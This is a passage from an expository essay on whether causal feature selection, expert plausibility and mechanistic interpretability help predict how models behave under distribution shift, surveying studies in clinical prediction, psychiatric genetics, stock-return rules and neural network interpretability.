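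Leaving out a useful feature also tends to increase error more than keeping a useless one. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured this on 3,450 artificial tasks with known causal structure. A target's Markov boundary consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once these features are known, the rest add no information about the target. Restricting models to the true boundary cut the typical error by 35% for a simple linear model but by only 4% for boosted trees, which already ignore most useless features.

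The benefit largely disappeared when programs had to estimate the boundary from data. With one program's estimates, TabPFN, a neural network built for tables, beat its own full-feature result on at most 5% of tasks. All the test data came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment didn't test performance under distribution shift. It still helps explain Nastl and Hardt's results, because even the true boundary helped little in tables with fewer than 200 features, and 12 of their 16 tables had fewer than 60.

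### Causal knowledge as a guide

Developers can use causal knowledge without discarding every feature that fails a causal test. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features, loosely guided by an approximate causal structure. On census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of those three moves, a rival system guided by correlations did worse than a model with the original features. This is some of the better evidence that causal knowledge can help with real shifts, although the two systems may also differ in other ways.

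Zuo and Wang's method selects which features to use in each new domain. It can learn when to drop a feature only if some non-causal relations have broken down in its training domains. Models that adjust every coefficient to the new domain can make large errors when that domain is very different from the training domains. In one version of the census test, such a model had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, whose statistics lay far outside the range of the training states, compared with 0.89 for Zuo and Wang's method and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

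A few confirmed cases from the new domain can guide the choice instead. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example in which a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. In the new domain, the average level of one symptom changes by t for reasons unrelated to the disease, where 1 is the standard deviation of the symptom's own random variation. The mean squared errors are

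- 1/3 + t²/9 with all four features,
- 1 with the causes only,
- 1/2 with the causes and the symptom that didn't change.

Using the causes alone works better than using the full set only if t is above about 2.45. Adding the unchanged symptom to the causes lowers that threshold to about 1.22 and halves the error, but a developer has to know which symptom will stay the same.

Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of confirmed cases needed to choose between two such models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors. No method can choose reliably with far fewer. In their simulations, four cases were too few when the shift was moderate, and eight gave much better results. A hospital in this position would therefore need few cases to avoid a bad mistake. It would need many only if the two models had similar errors, in which case choosing the worse one would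 do little harm.

### Clinical prediction models

Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk from facts such as age, blood pressure and test results. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) reviewed methods for building models that work on new groups of patients in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. From 1,761 articles they kept 18, some of which proposed choosing predictors with a causal diagram. One approach keeps only the causes of the outcome. It suits prognosis, where doctors predict a disease from its risk factors, but it is useless for diagnosis from symptoms, which are effects of the disease. Another keeps the Markov boundary, which consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In a third, experts identify which relations will differ at the new hospital,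 and the modellers remove the influence of those relations from the model.

In the literature the review covers, up to September 2023, external validation (testing a model on patients from elsewhere) has not shown that these methods work better. Ploddi and colleagues report no head-to-head comparison on real patients and leave that to future research. They note that developers rarely use the causal methods, all of which rely on strong assumptions about the diagram.

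The review describes an external test of a method that used no causal knowledge. The method's developer combined models from several health databases and tested the combined model on a database left out of training. It ranked the new patients better, but its risk estimates didn't match how often the outcome occurred.

Nastl and Hardt's health tasks are the closest substitute for the missing comparison, and their results don't favor selecting causal features. But their strict standard was severe for this purpose, since it kept only 5 of 7,491 features in the two intensive-care tasks. Few doctors with thousands of facts about a patient would use only five to predict whether the patient will die.

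### Are the test shifts too mild?

If real shifts are usually small, the worst-case guarantee for causal features protects against large shifts that seldom happen. But the results above understate how well causal features work if researchers happen to test on small shifts while hospitals face large ones.

In many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in new domains, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". We would expect the reverse if models gained accuracy in the training domain from shortcuts that fail in new ones. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that these benchmarks don't contain the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a reliable test needs non-causal relations that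 either reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise.

Averages can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard collections for groups of test cases on which the usual pattern doesn't hold. They found groups, sometimes making up more than half of the test data, on which models with higher accuracy in their training domain had lower accuracy. Such a search tends to find the worst groups, so it doesn't show how models would behave in a typical new domain. But a clinic whose patients resembled one of those groups would be wrong to pick the model that scored best in its training domain.

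How severe the shifts in a test collection should be depends on what a researcher wants to know. A collection without strong shifts can't show a benefit that the theory predicts only for strong shifts. But a collection chosen because its non-causal relations reverse will favor causal features almost automatically, as Machlanski and colleagues' simulation did, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how often to expect a reversal. Nastl and Hardt's domains were real groups of people, not built to make non-causal features fail. But they weren't a random sample of the places where organizations use models, so they are only rough evidence of how severe ordinary shifts are.

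A fairer test could use blind expert ratings, like the X-ray study outlined earlier, but give credit for plausible effects of the target as well as plausible causes. For each real change of setting, such as a move from one hospital to another, researchers would train two models that are equally accurate in the original setting, one on highly rated features and the other on poorly rated ones, and compare them in the new setting. They would also measure how much each feature's relation to the target had changed, to see whether any benefit appears only when the shift is severe.

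Nastl and Hardt name two tasks in which causal methods might prove useful. One is predicting deaths in a hospital after it changes its clinical information system. The other is predicting pneumonia deaths among patients treated outside the hospital. These patients don't get intensive care, so asthma should no longer look protective.

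## How has plausibility fared as a guide in medicine, genetics and finance?

Nobody has yet run the fairer test outlined above. But doctors, geneticists and financial economists have long chosen treatments, genes and investment rules because they seemed to make sense, and researchers have sometimes counted how many of those choices worked. Some of these counts cover many more cases than any available from radiology. None directly tests whether a model will work at the next hospital, so each applies only partly to machine learning.

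### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which its main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes Howick's account of why doctors feared these beats. The heart may pump too little blood, and the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is usually fatal without treatment. Heart attack survivors with extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, so they could reasonably expect the drugs to save lives.

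The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that worked. They then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs should have prevented nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular rhythms, but there were 33 of these events among patients taking the two drugs and 9 among those taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

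The case for the drugs was that they suppress extra heartbeats and that suppressing extra heartbeats prevents deaths. The researchers had confirmed the first claim in every patient they randomized. Only plausibility and a correlation supported the second claim, which was wrong for these two drugs.

Extra beats were still a useful predictor of sudden death in untreated patients. A model that relied on them could have worked well at many hospitals, then underestimated the danger to patients on encainide, whose tracings looked better while their risk rose. Unlike the asthma rule, an association between fewer extra beats and lower risk would have given a reviewer no reason to question it.

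Howick uses the trial to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests heavily biased the research, so the case isn't a fair test of such reasoning. Even if Howick is right, this is one trial, and it is famous because the result was so bad.

Direct tests can also lead to overconfidence. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the trial's result to many kinds of heart disease the trial hadn't covered, often without direct data. The original researchers had written that they didn't know whether the result applied to other patients.

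The overall record of new drugs is a better guide to how often drugs with plausible mechanisms fail. According to *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024), only about 10% of clinical programs end in approval. Companies presumably had a plausible mechanism for nearly all of them, or they wouldn't have paid for trials. Some programs failed because of side effects or cost rather than a wrong mechanism. The figure also can't show whether drugs without a plausible mechanism would have done worse, because companies seldom test them.

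### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. His examples, recounted in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), include aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, which they have used to stabilize mood for half a century without being sure why it works. London concluded that tested accuracy should matter more than explanation in medical AI too, and called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

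His examples are strong evidence against requiring a known mechanism, since that rule would have kept aspirin from patients. They are weaker evidence about how often unexplained treatments work, because a list of drugs still in use leaves out those that doctors tried and abandoned. Aspirin was also unexplained but didn't contradict anything doctors knew, so it doesn't show that they should ignore a contradiction.

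Hatherley and his coauthors agree that London's comparison refutes the view that medicine should never use opaque systems. But they object that an accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing the algorithm make even a minor mistake, especially if they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand might therefore do more good. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that understandable models have to be less accurate.

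These are reasons to want models that doctors can understand, but they don't show that such models generalize better. If a doctor ignores an accurate model because its reasoning looks strange, patients lose the benefit of its predictions.

Researchers have begun to test medical AI in drug-style trials. One trial randomly assigned 80,033 women to have their breast X-rays read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and the AI system reduced the staff's workload. But in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski doubt that we can infer how well trials will work for AI from the fact that AI, like drugs, is opaque. Medical researchers learned from experience that trials work for drugs despite that opacity.

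They also point out that shortcuts and distribution shifts are hard to anticipate when nobody knows which features a model uses. This limits how far London's examples apply to machine learning. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical at every hospital, while a model's input changes with the scanner, the software and the staff's habits. Trial results from three hospitals may therefore be a better guide to how a drug will perform at a fourth than to how a model will.

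### Genes chosen for biological reasons

Psychiatric genetics produced many plausible ideas that researchers later tested together. Researchers looking for genes that affect the risk of depression used to choose candidates on biological grounds. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, which carries signals between brain cells, so genes involved in handling serotonin were natural choices. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that by 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups' results agreed. For 26 of the genes, researchers had pooled the results of several studies, and seven of those genes had a statistically significant link to depression.

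*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) reports a preregistered test of 18 candidate genes for depression, each of which had already been studied at least ten times. The new samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. The researchers found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants in these genes affected depression, either alone or in combination with hardships such as childhood abuse. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

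That last comparison is the most useful because the candidates and the other genes were tested in the same way in the same people. If biological reasoning had picked out the right genes, the candidates should have done better than the others. For these genes, being a plausible candidate had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Genome-wide searches take the opposite approach and test variants across the whole genome, with no biological reason for choosing any of them. They make up for this by demanding much stronger statistical evidence. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains how an influential 2007 study chose its threshold, using the formula

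odds that a finding is real = prior odds × power / α

where power is the chance of detecting a real association and α is the chance that a variant with no effect passes the test. The researchers assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and a power of 0.5, and they wanted final odds of 10 to 1. That requires α = 0.0000005. They reported 21 associations between variants and diseases, and later studies confirmed virtually all of them.

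The same formula shows how strong a biological argument candidate-gene researchers needed. With the usual α of 0.05 and the same power, final odds of 10 to 1 require prior odds of 1 to 1. The argument for a candidate would therefore have to raise the odds from 1 in 100,000 to 1 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 100,000. Even the strict experts in the earlier example had a ratio of only 2.

Genome-wide findings have held up well since then. *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* reports that 5,343 of 6,289 associations from earlier searches (85%) also appeared in a large British sample. The rate was 95% for traits measured on a scale and 58% for yes-or-no traits, such as having a disease. A more lenient threshold in the second sample raised the lower figure.

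The two kinds of study also differed in size and statistical strictness, so this success doesn't show that ignoring biology is better than using it. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS*, a review of research on chronic fatigue syndrome, describes a typical candidate study that compared nine variants of one gene in 40 patients and 42 healthy people. Four variants passed the usual 0.05 threshold, but none would have passed after a correction for testing nine, and none showed any association in the much larger British sample. A genome-wide search with the same 0.05 threshold and only 82 people would have produced far more false findings.

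The biology was partly right. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression and more than four million without it, and found genes that antidepressants act on among the associations more often than chance would explain. Earlier researchers were wrong to expect a few common variants to have large effects. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* calls many of the older findings "biologically plausible" but explains that the risk is spread over many genes, each with a very small effect. Biologists could predict roughly what kind of gene would matter, but not which variants or how large their effects would be.

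Confirmed associations also don't necessarily produce a good predictive model. Scores built from the 2025 results predicted depression in all the ancestry groups studied, but explained at most 5.8% of the variation in risk among Europeans. Scores built from real associations may also fail in other groups, as some of the eye-pressure scores did.

### Measured evidence of a cause

Geneticists can also provide stronger evidence for a drug than a plausible story about how it works. People inherit their genetic variants at conception, so a later illness can't have caused them. If people with a less active version of a gene rarely get a disease, that suggests a drug that blocks the gene's protein might prevent the disease.

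Minikel's team checked whether genetic evidence predicts a drug program's success. They assembled 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from development programs since 2000. They counted a pair as genetically supported if other research had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait, and 2,166 pairs qualified. Programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market as programs without it.

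If 10% of all programs succeed, then roughly 23% of those with genetic support succeed, compared with 9% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is a little under 3, which is useful to a company choosing among hundreds of targets, but about three quarters of the supported programs would still fail.

The advantage from genetic support also grew with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. A genome-wide search usually points to a stretch of DNA, and researchers then have to work out which nearby gene is responsible. The advantage was largest, at 3.7 times, for evidence from a catalog of mainly single-gene disorders, where the responsible gene is usually clearer. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, an earlier analysis, found a similar gap between these two kinds of evidence. The size of a variant's effect made no detectable difference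 to the advantage.

A genetic association alone was a poor guide to new drug targets. For type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs targeted 4 of the 19 genes with single-gene evidence, compared with 2 of the 645 genes that genome-wide searches had added since 2020.

Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programs had begun. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, since evidence that companies didn't yet have couldn't have led them to put more effort into a program. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that, for the same reason, earlier estimates of this kind don't show how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets from the start.

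Genetic support seems to help with drugs, but models limited to causal features did no better in Nastl and Hardt's tests. These results are compatible because a drug works only if its target affects the disease, whereas a feature can help predict an outcome without causing it. Measured causal evidence should therefore matter most for models whose users intend to change the features, such as a model that recommends lowering a patient's blood pressure.

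### Stock predictors with and without a theory

Finance has the most direct comparison between ideas that experts endorsed and patterns a computer found by searching. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) examines rules for ranking stocks by some fact about each company. One well-known rule uses the ratio of a company's accounting value to its market price. An investor buys the stocks at one end of the ranking and bets against those at the other, and the rule's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

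Chen and his coauthors took 173 rules from academic journals. For comparison, they had a computer build 29,315 rules from 242 accounting and market figures by dividing one figure, or its change over a year, by another. For each published rule, they kept the computer-built rules whose average return over the same years was more than two standard errors from zero. About 6,000 usually passed. If all the computer-built rules had been worthless, about 1,300 would have passed by luck.

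They scaled every rule to earn 1% a month in the original period, then looked at later years. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the published rules kept 53% of their return and the computer's rules kept 51%. The peer-reviewed rules therefore earned about 0.02 percentage points a month more than the computer's in those later years.

Some of the published rules had much better theoretical support than others. Two of the study's authors read each article and sorted the rules by the explanation it gave for their returns. In 34 cases the explanation was a reward for taking risk, in 105 it was investors' mistakes, and in 34 there was no settled explanation. The risk-based rules lost 66% of their return and the others lost 43%, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Economists might have expected the risk-based rules to last longest, since investors should go on demanding extra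 return for holding risky stocks.

Backing a rule with a mathematical model didn't help either. Only 24 rules had such a model, and the more rigorous the model, the worse the rule did on average. In one of the most elaborate models, companies that own a lot of real estate should be riskier and earn higher returns. The model matched many features of the American economy, but the rule based on it earned only 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023.

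The March 2025 version concluded that rules with risk explanations or economic models did worse than other rules, and suggested that reviewers mistake investors' errors for rewards for risk. The December 2025 revision claims, more cautiously, that neither helps, and adds that only research with no commitment to a theory "shows signs of outperformance". The newer wording fits the evidence better, because few rules had a risk explanation or a model. The advantage of research with no commitment to a theory may also come from its data, because many of its rules use past stock returns, which the computer's accounting ratios left out.

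The computer's rules weren't implausible, however. The 20 accounting figures that produced the strongest results from 1963 to 1980 all concerned subjects that economists later wrote about, such as investment, borrowing and unsold inventory. The study therefore compares rules that experts had explained with rules that nobody had explained yet, although many of those could have been given a reasonable explanation.

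Chen and colleagues also built 3,160 implausible rules from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, such as buying stocks whose tickers start with A and betting against those that start with B. The ticker rules that passed the same statistical test earned roughly nothing afterwards. So it was correct and useful to judge that companies' accounts might predict returns and ticker letters wouldn't, even though a detailed theory about a particular accounting ratio added almost nothing.

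They explain this by dividing a rule's original return into a lasting part and a temporary part. Choosing rules with high returns favors lucky rules as well as good ones. A theory improves the choice only if, among rules with the same past return, those it supports have a larger lasting part. The number of rules a computer tries doesn't matter by itself, which is why the accounting rules, though almost ten times as numerous, did far better than the ticker rules.

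This result is hard to apply to machine learning mainly because traders compete. Once a profitable pattern becomes known, they buy the stocks it favors, which raises the price and lowers the later return. Theory may have picked out more durable patterns that publication then weakened, while traders overlooked the computer's obscure ratios. Chen's team can't rule this out. The published rules' average return fell by half or more whether the team split the data at the end of each article's sample, at the spread of fast internet in 2004 or at the date that fitted each rule best. Monthly returns are also so noisy that five years of data aren't enough to tell whether a particular rule has stopped working.

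Publishing the signs of pneumonia doesn't change the disease, so a plausible medical feature is more likely to last than a plausible stock predictor. The financial result is a better guide to models that people have a reason to outwit, such as those used to set insurance prices or detect fraud.

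## Can a network's inner workings predict its behavior on new inputs?

The doctors, geneticists and economists in those studies were judging mechanisms in the world. A neural network's computation is also a mechanism, and researchers can read every number in it. If they could work out which rule a network follows, they might be able to predict its answers to new inputs. Several teams have tried this since 2025, with mixed results.

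### How researchers test a proposed mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by finding the steps of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require these explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so an explanation must imply what will happen if someone changes a step, and a different result would prove the explanation wrong.

Suppose a language model answers questions about whether a price falls within a range. A researcher proposes that the model checks the price against each limit and answers yes if it passes both checks, and that one part of the model's activations, the numbers it computes along the way, holds the result of the lower-limit check. With a range of $3 to $9, the model answers yes for a $5 item and no for a $2 item. The researcher then reruns the $5 question, but replaces that part of the activations with its values from the $2 question.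 If the proposal is right, the answer should change to no, even though the question still gives the price as $5.

This test is an interchange intervention. In symbols,

r_new = r₁ + P(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the activations for the two questions and P picks out the part that supposedly holds the result. For example, if the activations are (2, 5, 1) and (7, 0, 3) and P picks out the first number, the new activations are (7, 5, 1). The researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of questions and counts how often the answer changes as predicted. Ablation, which neutralizes a part of the model, is a cruder test.

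These tests show what the model does with the inputs the researcher tried. Predicting its behavior on other inputs requires assuming that it will keep using the same mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose the principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true, but that isn't evidence for it. Even if it is true, an algorithm that people understand may still fail to generalize.

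### Two rules for brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to answer yes or no to strings of round brackets. A network could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, the answer is yes if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to have its own earlier opening bracket.

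The two rules give different answers for the string "())(". It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule gives yes. But its third bracket has no open bracket to close, so the nesting rule gives no. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither, so a network could get every training answer right with either rule.

The 270 networks had one, two or three layers and differed in a few other settings and in their random starting numbers. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Of the networks, 66 answered yes every time, as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered no at least 90% of the time, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Many of the others fell in between.

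Another 18 networks followed a third rule on new strings, answering yes if the first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for about half of the strings that satisfy neither of the other two rules. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. If so, a correct description of how these networks handle familiar strings could still lead to wrong predictions about new ones.

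### Attention as a sign of the rule

The networks were transformers, the type behind most language models. A transformer's attention heads gather information from different positions in the input and give each position a weight. Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head assigned at the end of a string, where the network gives its answer. In some heads, the weights separated positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones from all other positions. In "())(", this is true only of the third position. The researchers said that a head tracked nesting if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

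They guessed that networks with such a head on familiar strings would follow the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule, meaning they answered no to more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head, so this sign missed the rest.

To see how much this adds to what a developer already knows, the researchers compared three ways of predicting which networks would follow the nesting rule. The first used the head. The second used five simple attention statistics with no obvious connection to nesting, such as the largest weight and the weight on the last tenth of the string. The third used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. The first column of results covers networks trained with the same settings as the networks used to fit the predictions,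 and the second covers networks trained with a combination of settings left out of the fitting.

| Basis for the prediction | AUROC, familiar settings | AUROC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who had already trained many similar networks would therefore have made better predictions without looking inside the network. When the settings were new, predictions based on them alone were little better than guessing, while both kinds of internal evidence kept some of their predictive value.

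The head that people could interpret predicted networks' behavior on the new strings no better than statistics they could not interpret. Its one advantage was that someone who understood brackets could have proposed it as a predictor before testing any networks, whereas the researchers had to fit the statistics to networks whose behavior on those strings they already knew.

Plausibility served a different purpose in this experiment than in the hospital examples. It helped the researchers guess what an internal pattern meant. A reviewer couldn't have used it to choose between the two rules, because both are easy to understand and nothing in the training data makes either one correct.

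### When the sign works against the rule

A head that tracks nesting seems like part of the mechanism for following the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head give equal weight to all the positions it could attend to. This removes the nesting-tracking pattern, although a network can in principle still follow the rule without it.

The effect of the ablation depended on the kind of head. Some heads always gave more weight to the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, as we would expect if the heads helped to carry it out. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, switched between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads followed the rule *more* closely after the ablation, so the heads had been interfering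 with the rule, even though their presence was a sign that a network followed it.

This reversal appeared when the researchers classified the heads by their patterns on the new strings. When they instead used patterns on familiar strings, the only ones available for a forecast, ablating either kind of head tended to weaken nesting. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings had a different pattern on the new ones, so the heads that interfered with the rule were not quite the same group as the heads that had predicted it.

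The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects across networks was just 0.24, perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, which left little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms make up for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. A part that can be ablated without changing results on familiar data may therefore still have a large effect on new data.

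### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. A network should turn "My cat does chase the dogs that do bark" into "Does my cat chase the dogs that do bark?" It could learn to move either the first helping verb or the main clause's helping verb to the front. These were the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My cat who doesn't bite does purr". Moving the main clause's helping verb gives "Does my cat who doesn't bite purr?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my cat who bite does purr?"

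The researchers looked for a head that gave a large weight to the main clause's helping verb on familiar sentences, and found one in 59 of the 79 networks. We can work out from the reported rates how many of those 59 followed the main-clause rule on new sentences.

| | Followed the main-clause rule | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Had the head | 45 | 14 |
| Lacked the head | 8 | 12 |

Before looking inside, we would give a network a 67% chance of following the rule. Finding the head raises this to 76%, and not finding it lowers it to 40%. The likelihood ratios are about 1.6 and one third, so the absence of the head was the stronger evidence. These networks all had the same design and training settings, so we couldn't have used those to predict which networks would follow the rule.

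Ablating these heads changed behavior on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average and didn't change it on familiar sentences. As far as the researchers could tell, the sign neither supported the rule nor worked against it in this case.

### Checking whether a model used the usual algorithm

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. They wanted to predict whether each of its answers was right without knowing the correct answer.

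In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were working at the café. Ben decided to give a cup to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that models do this by computing whether the correct name came first or second. Here it came first, so the answer is Anna.

The researchers' best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computed that position. Suppose the names in a new prompt are Chinese and the model answers with the first one. The researchers copy the activations that normally hold the position from this prompt into one about Tom and Sue that the model already answers correctly. If the model computed "first" for the new prompt, it should now answer Tom. The researchers repeat this with many prompts like the one about Tom and Sue. If the copied activations usually produce the expected answer, the researchers predict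 that the model's original answer was right. Otherwise, the model probably reached its answer some other way, and they predict that it was wrong.

The other tasks were to judge whether a price falls within a range, to name the country a city is in, to answer multiple-choice exam questions, and to follow an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives results for one of the two changes per task. The scores are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt.

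| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changed tests but had no consistent lead on familiar prompts. In the price task, for example, the probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency sign changed. The probe had itself apparently learned a shortcut, something that accompanied right answers only in the original prompts. Huang and colleagues found that many internal features predicted correctness on familiar prompts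 but few did on changed ones, and those few were mostly features the model used to produce its answer.

However, some activations in early layers predicted correctness poorly despite being part of the mechanism and having strong effects on the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these steps easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right, so the activations reveal little about whether the answer will be correct.

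This is the best evidence so far that knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its behavior on new inputs. It is less useful for comparing plausible mechanisms with implausible ones, because the researchers took their algorithms from earlier work, where people had used their knowledge of the tasks to propose sensible solutions. The researchers also chose changes that shouldn't require a different algorithm, so a model that kept using the sensible one would usually be right. The method had a much smaller lead on the exam questions, where the researchers knew only how a model picks an option, not how it does algebra or law.

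### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

People also infer mechanisms from accurate predictions. If a network predicts the paths of planets almost perfectly, a physicist might reasonably assume that it has learned something like the law of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions over time. On new systems from the same simulation, the transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

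The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented these quantities should have needed only a few examples. But when the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

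In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fitted the network's predictions made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. When the researchers gave a simpler program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

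A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so one could object that the network couldn't have determined the force. The researchers allowed for this by including two observations from each test system in the extra training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and still didn't get Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues inferred what the network had learned from how it behaved after further training, without looking inside it. That behavior may not reveal everything the network represents, but the experiment does show that near-perfect prediction of orbits is weak evidence that a network will apply Newton's law to a related problem. Kepler, too, predicted orbits accurately from their shapes before Newton explained them.

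The network predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen, even though it hadn't learned a sensible law. It failed when it had to predict the force on a planet instead of the planet's position. Someone who expected it to fail at both tasks because it didn't use Newton's law would have been wrong about orbits.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The networks often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves, because they had learned enough about the board for the original task. Networks that came closer to learning the board itself did better on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces.

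### Features with sensible names

For large language models, researchers often don't have an algorithm to test, so many have used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Another language model can then name each feature based on the texts that activate it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

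If the features a sparse autoencoder finds match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from them might hold up better on new data than one built from the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks. In eight of them, the test data differed from the training data. For example, the researchers translated the text or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. On the changed data, an ordinary classifier built from the raw activations generally did better than one built from the autoencoder's features, even though nobody can interpret the features the ordinary classifier relies on.

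One task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The feature for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it had been detecting the English words rather than the idea of a living room. Its name described the training examples correctly but too broadly, so a person who read the name would have expected the feature to transfer. Irrelevant features explained less of the problem. On two of the three tasks where the researchers removed features that a language model judged irrelevant, the scores rose by only 0.02 and 0.05.

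Labels can also make a good feature look implausible. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a reviewer who relied on the label would have rejected it.

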